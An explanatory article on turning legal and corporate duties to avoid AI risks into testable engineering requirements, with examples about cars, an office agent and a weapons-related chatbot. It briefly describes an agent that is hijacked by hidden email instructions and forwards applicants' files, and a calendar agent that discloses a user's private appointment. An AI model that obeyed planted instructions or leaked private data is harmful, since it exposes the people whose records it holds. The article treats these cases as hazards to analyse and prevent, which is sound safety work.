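# Specifying and verifying the avoidance of named risks as an engineering requirement for AI systems

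## What it means to require that a risk be avoided

Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices work from requirements, which are written conditions that the finished product must meet and that someone can check. Laws, technical standards and AI companies' safety policies place a looser demand on AI developers, who must avoid, prevent or reduce a particular risk, such as a collision, a leak of private records or assistance with a weapon. Engineers cannot design a system to meet such a demand, or check that it does, until the demand is worded precisely. They found precise wording for some risks long ago but are still looking for it for others.

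A named risk, also called an explicit risk, is a particular kind of harm that someone has stated in advance, along with a describable way it could come about. One example is "the car brakes too late and runs into the vehicle ahead." "AI turns out badly for society" is too vague to count, because it specifies neither the harm nor how it would happen.

### Three risks of rising difficulty

A self-driving car hitting the vehicle ahead is a physical event, and instruments can measure the speeds and distances that determine whether it happens. But the word "hit" can still be unclear. In *The meaning of requirements*, a software engineering paper, Michael Jackson (1997) observed that people may be unsure whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident, while nobody doubts whether a typist hit a particular key.

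An office agent, an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could breach a risk-avoidance requirement by sending confidential records outside the company. The breach would be an action at an interface, such as an email or an upload, that other software can detect and stop. But the message may not show whether a record is confidential or whether the recipient has a right to it, because both depend on facts about the company. Such agents are already in wide use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from a meeting of scientists, companies and governments, they often have broad access to private storage and email, and fraudsters can hijack them.

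One risk to avoid is that a chatbot gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The system produces only text, and any harm comes later, through another person's act. Some harmless and harmful experiments use the same laboratory protocols, and a user can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Several developers report that their own evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

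### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The whiplash of the driver in front is a harm. Leaked client records fit the definition awkwardly, since nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, also counts any other loss that regulation or the people concerned regard as harmful, so it covers the leak.

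ISO and IEC define a hazard as any potential source of harm. Systems engineers often use a narrower sense, which is more useful to a designer. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. A car two metres behind another at motorway speed is in a hazardous state. Whether they collide depends on what the driver in front does, but the designer can control the gap. Read literally, this definition would make every routine airline flight a hazard, because an aircraft in the air can meet a violent storm. *Definitions and Terminology* warns of this problem with a similar wording. Engineers therefore have to leave out the states that a system must enter to do its job.

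Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. One way to combine them, which goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711, is to calculate the expected value by multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity and adding up the products. Suppose a car has, each year, one chance in 1,000 of a scrape costing €5,000 and one chance in 100,000 of a crash costing €500,000. Each contributes €5 to the expected harm, so this measure counts the two risks equally. Harms can be added this way only if they all convert into a common unit. *Definitions and Terminology* allows for a list instead, with separate entries for deaths, property damage and lost habitats. Averages can also be misleading when a few extreme events account for most of the danger, as is plausibly the case with biological attacks.

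ISO/IEC further divide the probability of harm into three factors, any of which a designer can work on: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the event that triggers harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it has begun. For the car, these are how often it follows too closely, how often the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and whether there is room to swerve.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A car with automatic emergency braking can still slide into the vehicle ahead on black ice. ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some residual risk, so they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the context and on the current values of society. They also advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because the public tends to take it as a promise that nothing will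 go wrong.

### What risk management hands to the engineer

Organisations usually follow a set procedure to list risks and decide which ones matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides this procedure into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, broadly following the international standard ISO 31000. The office agent can illustrate what an engineer receives from each stage.

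Planning establishes the system's purpose, boundaries and likely users, along with the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk below which the company may use the system. The engineer learns, for instance, that the agent will read mail from strangers and that staff will use it in ways nobody intended. Identification then produces a register of risks. One entry might be that instructions hidden in an incoming email cause the agent to forward a client's file. A good register also records the assumptions and methods behind each entry, so that someone can review the entry when the product changes.

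During analysis, the engineer estimates the risk's likelihood and severity. According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that contain machine learning, rough grades such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to decide what to tackle first. These grades are less useful when the criterion is a number. During evaluation, the engineer compares the estimates with the criterion and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it.

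Mitigation means reducing the risk, and ISO/IEC prescribe an order for doing so. Designers should first change the product to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. For the agent, the first step could mean giving it no means of writing to outside addresses. If the business needs that ability, the next option is a filter on outgoing mail, and the last is a warning to staff. Design changes come first because experience shows that guards fail or people bypass them, and that users ignore instructions. After each change, the team estimates the risk again, and it repeats the cycle until the risk is tolerable. It must also check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one.

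For the most capable general-purpose systems, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly express their risk criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards, rather than as a likelihood and severity of harm. An engineer can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine how much risk those safeguards must remove.

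### Requirement and specification, verification and validation

A decision to reduce a risk still has to become a statement about what someone will build. Jackson distinguishes requirements from specifications, which people conflate in everyday speech. A requirement is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. A specification is a condition on what happens where the machine and the world meet, stated in terms of what the machine can sense and control.

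In his example, the requirement is that a lift comes to the floor where somebody has pressed the button. The controller can only read sensors and operate a motor, so its specification is to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor at the right floor and switch the motor off. This brings the lift car level with the floor only because the car rises a further eight inches after the motor stops, and the sensor comes on just over eight inches below the floor. That fact about the equipment is an environment assumption. For the self-driving car, the requirement is that it does not hit the vehicle ahead. A specification might be that the brakes engage within a stated fraction of a second whenever the radar measures a gap below the distance stated for the current speed.

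This distinction explains why there are two kinds of checking, verification and validation. In NASA's guidance for engineers, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Engineers do this by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, and NASA expects them to have an acceptance criterion for each statement before they begin. Validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in the environment where people will use it. Jackson's distinction allows stricter definitions, in which verification compares the system with its specification and validation checks whether the specification and the finished system serve the real need.

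Testers can verify on a track that the brakes engage at the specified gap. If the designers calculated that gap for dry asphalt, the car will pass the test but may still hit the vehicle ahead on a wet road, which is a failure of validation. The office agent can fail in the same way if its mail filter blocks every file with the label "confidential", as specified, but the company's staff seldom label anything. Jackson regarded such mismatches as a separate class of failure from programming errors. The software satisfies its specification, but the result may still be disastrous.

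### Never, rarely enough, or as rarely as practicable

A requirement to "avoid" a risk does not specify how much avoidance is enough. In the strictest sense, it means that the harm must never occur. Ziosi and colleagues cite a safety goal of this form, that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". One counterexample disproves the claim that a system meets such a goal, but successful trials alone cannot prove it, however many there are. Engineers must either give an argument that covers every case or remove the means by which the harm could occur. For example, an agent with no connection to the outside world cannot email a record to a stranger. Absolute wording can also hide a limit, as the goal about single failures does not cover two parts that fail together.

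A second sense is "rarely enough", which requires a numerical limit. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit tolerates the event in principle, but compliance is hard to demonstrate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The limit also needs a unit. *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year and quotes an older figure for air travel of about 1 in 4.5 million per flight. Comparing the two requires knowing how many flights a person takes in a year. The choice between a rate per answer, per user and per year matters just as much for a chatbot, because a tiny rate per answer can add up to many failures across millions of users.

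"Avoid" can also mean "allow as rarely as practicable", which safety engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The developer has to show that further reductions are not reasonably practicable, rather than meet a fixed figure. What is practicable changes with the state of the art, so ISO/IEC call for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. A product that complied last year may fall short this year even if it has not changed.

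Whether anyone can verify that a risk has been avoided therefore depends on whether "avoided" means that the harm never happens or that it happens rarely. No one can guarantee that a car on a public road will never hit the vehicle ahead, because another driver may cut in and leave no room to stop. Investigators can, however, check that collisions are rare by counting them. Many people would want a general-purpose chatbot never to contribute to biological weapons, but "never" is the requirement its developer can do least to prove.

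### Stating, measuring and showing

Whether avoiding a risk can serve as an engineering requirement depends on whether avoidance can be stated precisely, measured, and shown to hold to the level demanded.

A requirement can be precise and still be hard to measure or verify. For example, the requirement that a chatbot must not raise a would-be attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point is precise, but nobody can run the experiment with real attackers. Researchers instead use uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the AI system. The aviation figure is precise and measurable in principle, but showing that a new design meets it would take more test flights than any programme could afford.

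A requirement can also be clear but impossible for a given machine to meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early, but an ordinary lift controller cannot tell passengers apart. A rule that a chatbot must never assist anyone who intends to build a weapon has much the same defect, because what a user types may not reveal their intention.

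AI safety researchers have adopted part of this engineering scheme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, divides its work on system development into specification and validation, design, and verification. It covers mainly general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition keeps this structure, explicitly excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems, and gives societal resilience its own section, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention to be insufficient. According to both editions, methods that put a numerical bound on the probability of a behaviour cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced general-purpose systems.

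## Turning a policy duty into a testable statement and an acceptable level

Laws in Europe and California impose duties to reduce AI risks, and AI companies have promised much the same in published policies. To turn these texts into requirements, engineers need wording that every reader will interpret the same way, and then a figure for how much risk is acceptable. The figure is usually harder to obtain, because choosing it means deciding how much harm other people should tolerate.

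### What the legal texts demand

The most detailed duty of this kind in the European Union's AI Act is Article 9, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, then requires them to eliminate or reduce those risks "in as far as technically feasible" through "adequate design and development". The residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

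The testing clause comes closest to engineering practice because it requires the provider to set numbers before seeing the results, though the clause itself contains none. The clause on reducing risk was stricter in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which called for reduction "as far as possible". Read literally, that would have required a provider to use any means possible.

Article 9 does not yet apply. Legislators postponed it in 2026, partly because the accompanying technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

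General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define their own measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They commit to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

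California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few specified ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and then comply with it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vaguer framework will make it harder for a prosecutor to show that the company broke it.

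### The clauses against engineers' writing rules

The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) contains 42 rules for wording requirements. Several list expressions to avoid, including vague terms such as "adequate", "appropriate", "reasonable", "relevant" and "sufficient", and escape clauses such as "so far as is possible", "as appropriate" and "to the extent practical". Writers should also avoid "not" and unachievable absolutes such as "never", make the responsible entity the subject of the sentence, and give a measurable target.

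| Text | Wording | Rule at issue | What the engineer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | Escape clauses | The point at which reduction may stop |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Responsible entity as subject; measurable target | The judge and the measure |
| AI Act, Article 9(8) | Thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Vague terms | The thresholds |
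| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers for each risk | Measurable target, left to the signatory | The tiers |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Measurable target, met for severity only | A probability |
| A strict company rule (invented) | "The chatbot shall never help anyone build a weapon" | Absolutes | A test that could ever end |

The rules against "not" and "never" are awkward here because a requirement to avoid something is negative. Tests alone cannot confirm "shall not leak records", so the usual remedy is to state a maximum rate or describe what the system should do instead.

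A law can fail these rules and still be well drafted. INCOSE treats a requirement as the product of a "formal transformation", in which engineers turn a need or some other source into an obligation that someone can verify. A statute is one such source, and the rules it fails show how much of the transformation remains.

### Rewriting one clause

Suppose the office agent from the earlier examples also sorts job applications, which makes it a high-risk system. One of its named risks is sending an applicant's file to someone outside the hiring team. The figures in this example are invented.

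For this risk, Article 9(5) in effect requires the provider to reduce leaks as far as technically feasible through adequate design. A tester examines the product rather than the provider, so the first step is to make the agent the subject of the requirement: "The agent shall avoid leaking applicants' files as far as technically feasible."

"Leaking" and "applicants' files" now need definitions. The team might define recruitment material as any text or attachment from the recruitment database, and a leak as a message that sends such material to an address not on the hiring team's list. Two testers will then mostly agree on whether a given message is a leak. The sentence becomes "The agent shall avoid sending recruitment material to unlisted addresses as far as technically feasible."

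Next, a rate replaces both the escape clause and the word "avoid", which is an implicit negative: "The agent shall send recruitment material to an unlisted address in fewer than one in 100,000 outgoing messages."

This rate means little until the team specifies the conditions. An agent may meet it easily when all its incoming mail is honest, but fail once a fraudster writes in. INCOSE also has a rule to state conditions explicitly instead of leaving readers to infer them. The finished requirement might be: "When 1% of incoming messages contain a hidden instruction to forward a file, the agent shall send recruitment material to an unlisted address in fewer than one in 100,000 outgoing messages."

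A tester can set up such a mailbox, count the leaks and report a pass or a fail. But the rewritten sentence lets a provider stop at the stated rate, whereas Article 9 would require it to cut leaks by a further 90% if it could do so cheaply. A careful team would therefore keep the original duty alongside the stated rate and lower the rate as better methods appear. Somebody also had to choose the figure of one in 100,000, because it came from neither the Act nor the writing rules.

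### Why legislators leave the terms open

Legislators can reply that they left these terms open on purpose. The Act covers recruitment software, exam grading and parts of medical devices, and no single number suits them all. A figure fixed in 2024 might also be obsolete before the law applied. EU product law therefore states essential requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Under the AI Act, the authorities presume that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that these bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its Official Journal.

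British safety law is good evidence that an open term can work. Since 1974, employers have had to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that INCOSE's rule on escape clauses would exclude. The Court of Appeal had already interpreted the phrase in a 1949 case about a miner's death, holding that an employer may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject a guard that costs £1 million and would prevent harm worth £400,000, but a cost of two and a half times the benefit may well not be grossly disproportionate. Inspectors, published guidance and numerical limits have clarified much of what the ruling left open.

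The AI Act does not yet have this support. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had published one standard, on providers' quality management. The most important standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft.

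The draft standard gives engineers part of what they need. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it requires providers to set objective criteria for the acceptability of individual risks and of the overall residual risk. But, like the Act, it specifies no acceptable levels. Providers must set their own, following the draft's process for choosing and documenting them.

Leaving manufacturers to set acceptable levels of risk has a respectable precedent in the international risk-management standard for medical devices. Medical engineers, however, can consult further standards for particular kinds of equipment, which contain figures such as the largest electric current that may leak into a patient. Few comparable figures exist for AI systems. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, also argues that further guidance and delegated acts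 are needed to keep the Act's safeguards effective as the technology changes.

Leaving the detail to standards bodies also moves a public decision into technical committees. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission over how openly those committees work. General-purpose models have no such process to make more open, because the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. It recommends the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not bring the presumption of compliance.

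### Where established limits come from

Other industries have numerical limits, and their origins show what a regulator needs to set one. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours began with accident records. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each failure.

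So the famous figure combines a measurement, a policy decision and a round guess. It has worked well, partly because engineers can calculate the failure rate of a hydraulic system from the known failure rates of its parts. Chatbot developers have no accident record for AI-assisted biological attacks, and their systems have no parts with known failure rates.

British regulators developed their limits for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and later extended the approach to other industries. They regard a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. They consider a risk below about 1 in 1 million per year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and the test of gross disproportion applies. The numerical limits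 put bounds on this open-ended duty. Because the duty still applies below the upper limit, operators can't treat that limit as a target.

These limits protect individuals, and they were meant for the few people who work at or live near a hazardous site. They are unsuitable for a product that exposes everybody. In a country of 69 million people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for each person would permit 6,900 deaths a year. Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The UK's general guidance treats an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. For nuclear accidents with 100 or more deaths, the inspectors' basic level is 1 in 100,000 per year, and their objective is 1 in 10 million.

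The general British guidance and California's SB 53 use almost the same severity threshold, about 50 people. The British guidance also sets a maximum frequency, so an analyst can check whether an estimated risk is within the limit. The Californian definition specifies which events count as catastrophes but sets no limit on their probability.

### Risk limits, capability thresholds and marginal risk

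A direct risk limit for AI would have the British form, with a severity and a maximum probability. Its main advantage is that it limits the harm itself, so a developer may choose any mix of safeguards that keeps the total risk below the limit. It also lets outsiders scrutinise the developer's judgement. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can hardly examine it or notice when it becomes looser.

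The argument against a probability limit is that nobody can estimate the probability well. Two competent analysts could differ by a factor of 1,000 on the yearly chance that a chatbot contributes to an epidemic. If the limit lies between their estimates, whether the system passes depends on which analyst the company hired.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds for this reason. They can test before release whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol, without having to guess how many people want to misuse it. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each threshold with a safeguard requirement, so that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness. The developer should set both levels by modeling how the harm would occur, so that safeguards that meet the requirement keep the residual risk within the tolerance.

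Without that last step, the pair of levels has no known connection to risk. The danger also depends on more than capability. It can grow after a model has passed, even if the model hasn't changed, if attackers become more skilled or laboratory work becomes cheaper. Ten of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined did little or nothing in their frameworks to track such outside changes.

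Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic's safeguard standard for one class of its models concerns information that greatly increases an attacker's ability "relative to other available tools". This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A chatbot that withholds a fact any student can find in a university library prevents little harm and inconveniences many honest users. Marginal risk also suits experiments, since uplift studies measure this kind of difference.

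A limit on added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose each company may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk from the models already available. Ten such releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). Several companies do measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry. A fixed baseline prevents this drift. SB 53 has something close to one, because it exempts information that the public can obtain in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so one company's lapse does not excuse another's. Even with a fixed baseline, people have to agree on how to measure risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological evaluations hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting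 formats differ.

These approaches work best together. A risk limit can determine where to set the capability thresholds, and uplift studies can supply some of the evidence for that calculation. A marginal-risk criterion is the weakest of them on its own, because a developer can meet it while total risk grows.

### What companies have committed to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and rated what each document committed the company to do. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

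The results were weakest on analysing and evaluating risk, where even that imaginary company would have reached only 39%. None of the 12 stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave a severity without a probability. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Eight companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would be meaningful. No company set a measurable level for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them succeed.

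These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. The raters had to use judgement on borderline wording, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and companies revise them often. But readers can confirm the absence of a stated probability from the text itself, regardless of how anyone weighted the criteria.

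The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since reached a similar conclusion about the UK. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, which differs from the draft European standard's answer. The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but this duty would be as open-ended as Article 9 unless the government also defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

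### A worked risk budget

Even if a government set a limit on the rate of catastrophes, an engineer would still have to convert it into a rate that a tester can observe. All figures below are invented.

Suppose a chatbot may cause at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years, where a catastrophe is a biological attack that kills at least 50 people. This limit is twice as strict as the British one for industrial accidents of that size. If the chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, it will hold about 3.65 × 10¹⁵ in 10,000 years, so the limit is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ catastrophes per conversation. That rate is far too low to verify by testing.

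Nearly all those conversations are about homework, recipes and code, and carry no such risk. If ten a day are serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, that makes 36.5 million attempts over 10,000 years. A limit of one catastrophe in that time is then about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per attempt.

Most attempts would come to nothing even if the chatbot answered them, because the person may lack the materials, skill or persistence. Others might have succeeded without help. Suppose that one real answer in 1,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The acceptable frequency of answers is then 1,000 times the acceptable frequency of catastrophes, so the chatbot may answer at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of such attempts, or one in 36,500. That limit is testable, although confirming it would take more than 100,000 trials without a failure.

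The billion conversations cancel out, so the testable limit depends only on the limit set by policy, the number of malicious attempts and the share of decisive answers. The last two are guesses. If both are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the testable limit changes by a factor of 100.

| Malicious attempts per day | Real answers that prove decisive | Attempts the chatbot may answer |
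|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 365 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36,500 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3.65 million |

A chatbot that answers one malicious attempt in 10,000 would pass comfortably on the first row and fail badly on the last, even though its behaviour and the public limit are the same in both. The allowance also shrinks if several products share it. If five companies with similar chatbots share the limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, each chatbot may answer only a fifth as often.

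Developers' usage records give some idea of how many people make such attempts, though the most careful attackers will look like ordinary users. Uplift studies measure how much an answer helps a novice in the laboratory, but not how many novices would go on to attack anyone. A developer who publishes the one-in-36,500 limit should therefore publish the two assumptions with it, so that others can recalculate the limit when better evidence arrives.

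## Deriving a requirement on the system from a hazard

The limit of one answered attempt in 36,500 would protect the public only if two guesses about attackers were right. Every requirement on a system similarly depends on facts about the outside world. Requirements engineers have a compact way to write down this dependence, and safety engineers have a procedure for deriving a rule for a single component from a feared loss. Together, these methods work well for the car and tolerably for the office agent, but they fail partway through for the chatbot.

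### What must follow from what

The central relation comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. In Jackson's notation it reads:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. If the argument holds only when the road is dry, that assumption belongs in E.

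Both R and E may mention events that the machine cannot detect, such as a stranger reading a client's file, but E covers only what is true regardless of the machine. S may mention only what the machine can sense or control, and a programmer must be able to satisfy it without further knowledge of the world. For Jackson, a prohibition in a specification therefore takes the form "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur". The machine must be able to work out whether c is true from what it has sensed so far, and e must be something it controls. "Whenever the recipient is not on the list, do not send the message" has this form.

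A system can meet its specification and still fail to prevent harm if an assumption about its environment is false. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters when it received a touchdown signal. The legs vibrated as they unfolded and set off the signal while the craft was still in the air, so it crashed. The false assumption was that the signal would occur only on the ground.

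The machine can also make an assumption false. E must describe the world as it will be once the system is in use, and Jackson notes that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, if automated cars leave long gaps, other drivers may learn to cut into them.

### From losses to constraints

The relation defines a finished derivation but gives no method for finding one. A widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Her work addresses accidents in which every part works as specified, so STPA covers the commands and feedback between parts.

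Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses they will not accept. The analysts list the hazards that could lead to those losses, then invert each hazard into a constraint. For the car, the loss is death or injury, the hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the constraint is that it must keep one. The handbook warns against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because that makes the definition circular. Its own example of a vehicle that "does not maintain safe distance" comes close to this fault, since somebody still has to work out which distance is safe.

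In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, the commands they give and the feedback they use. In the third step, they consider four ways each command could create a hazard. An earlier *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) pairs each way with a standard form of constraint. The table applies these forms to the car's brake command, using invented figures.

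| Unsafe command | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The gap is too short and the car does not brake | Brake when the gap is below the limit |
| Given when harmful | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | Do not brake hard when nothing is ahead |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts two seconds after the gap becomes too short | Start braking within 0.5 seconds |
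| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car keeps slowing after the gap has reopened | Release the brakes within one second of that point |

The second row is needed because a car could satisfy the first simply by braking unnecessarily. In the fourth step, the analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur. For instance, a dirty radar could report too long a gap, so they add a requirement that the car detect when its radar is dirty.

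*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. The loss is the user's privacy, and the requirement is that notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises including it.

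No program can check that requirement directly, because "private" needs interpretation. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine it into a specification on data flows. All details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no call to the email tool may include data that must be kept private from the recipient. Software between the agent and its tools can enforce this specification, but it needs a correct label on every piece of data, so the correctness of the labels is an environment assumption. Doshi and colleagues want the tools to supply the labels, and accept that there would need to be some further reason to trust labels from an open market of tools.

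In STPA, restating a hazard as a constraint is the easy part. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the method to advanced AI, derives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities "at all times". Engineers cannot build to this constraint until someone defines how to compare a safeguard with a capability. Someone also has to decide which losses count. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats as open questions how developers should establish, approve and revise such requirements, and whether the requirements cover everyone affected.

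### Hazard analysis with language models

STPA is slow and needs experienced analysts, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 stakeholders and derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model generated the hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The team would not have anticipated some of the hazards, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Hong and colleagues still warn against full automation, because developers have to judge which hazards are severe enough to matter.

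*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested that kind of judgement using 3,000 cases collected from industrial car projects, all about a car that accelerates when it should not. Under the car industry standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. A lookup table then converts the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the later requirements must be.

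The nine models Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5, were good at naming who was at risk, but the best scored only 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the hazardous event arises. The best score for choosing the safety level was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Pairs of human engineers who reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions. The models made a dangerous error more often when asked to write out their reasoning first. They assigned 41% of the hazards that needed a safety level to ordinary quality control, up from 15%. Newer models may do better, and the test covered only one kind of fault.

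Language models can also produce constraints that are useless to an engineer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) applies STPA to the analysis tools themselves and lists typical faults, such as citing a standard that does not exist or writing a constraint too vague to test. The paper's own tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or justify leaving it out. This prevents many omissions, but the model also drafts the list of controllers, so any controller it omits gets no entries.

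A reviewer can catch more of these faults if the output is traceable. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that bases its scenarios on incident reports from a NASA database, and presents the scenarios as material for expert review. On this evidence, language models are good at proposing hazards, but experts should still rate the hazards.

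### Giving a constraint to a learned component

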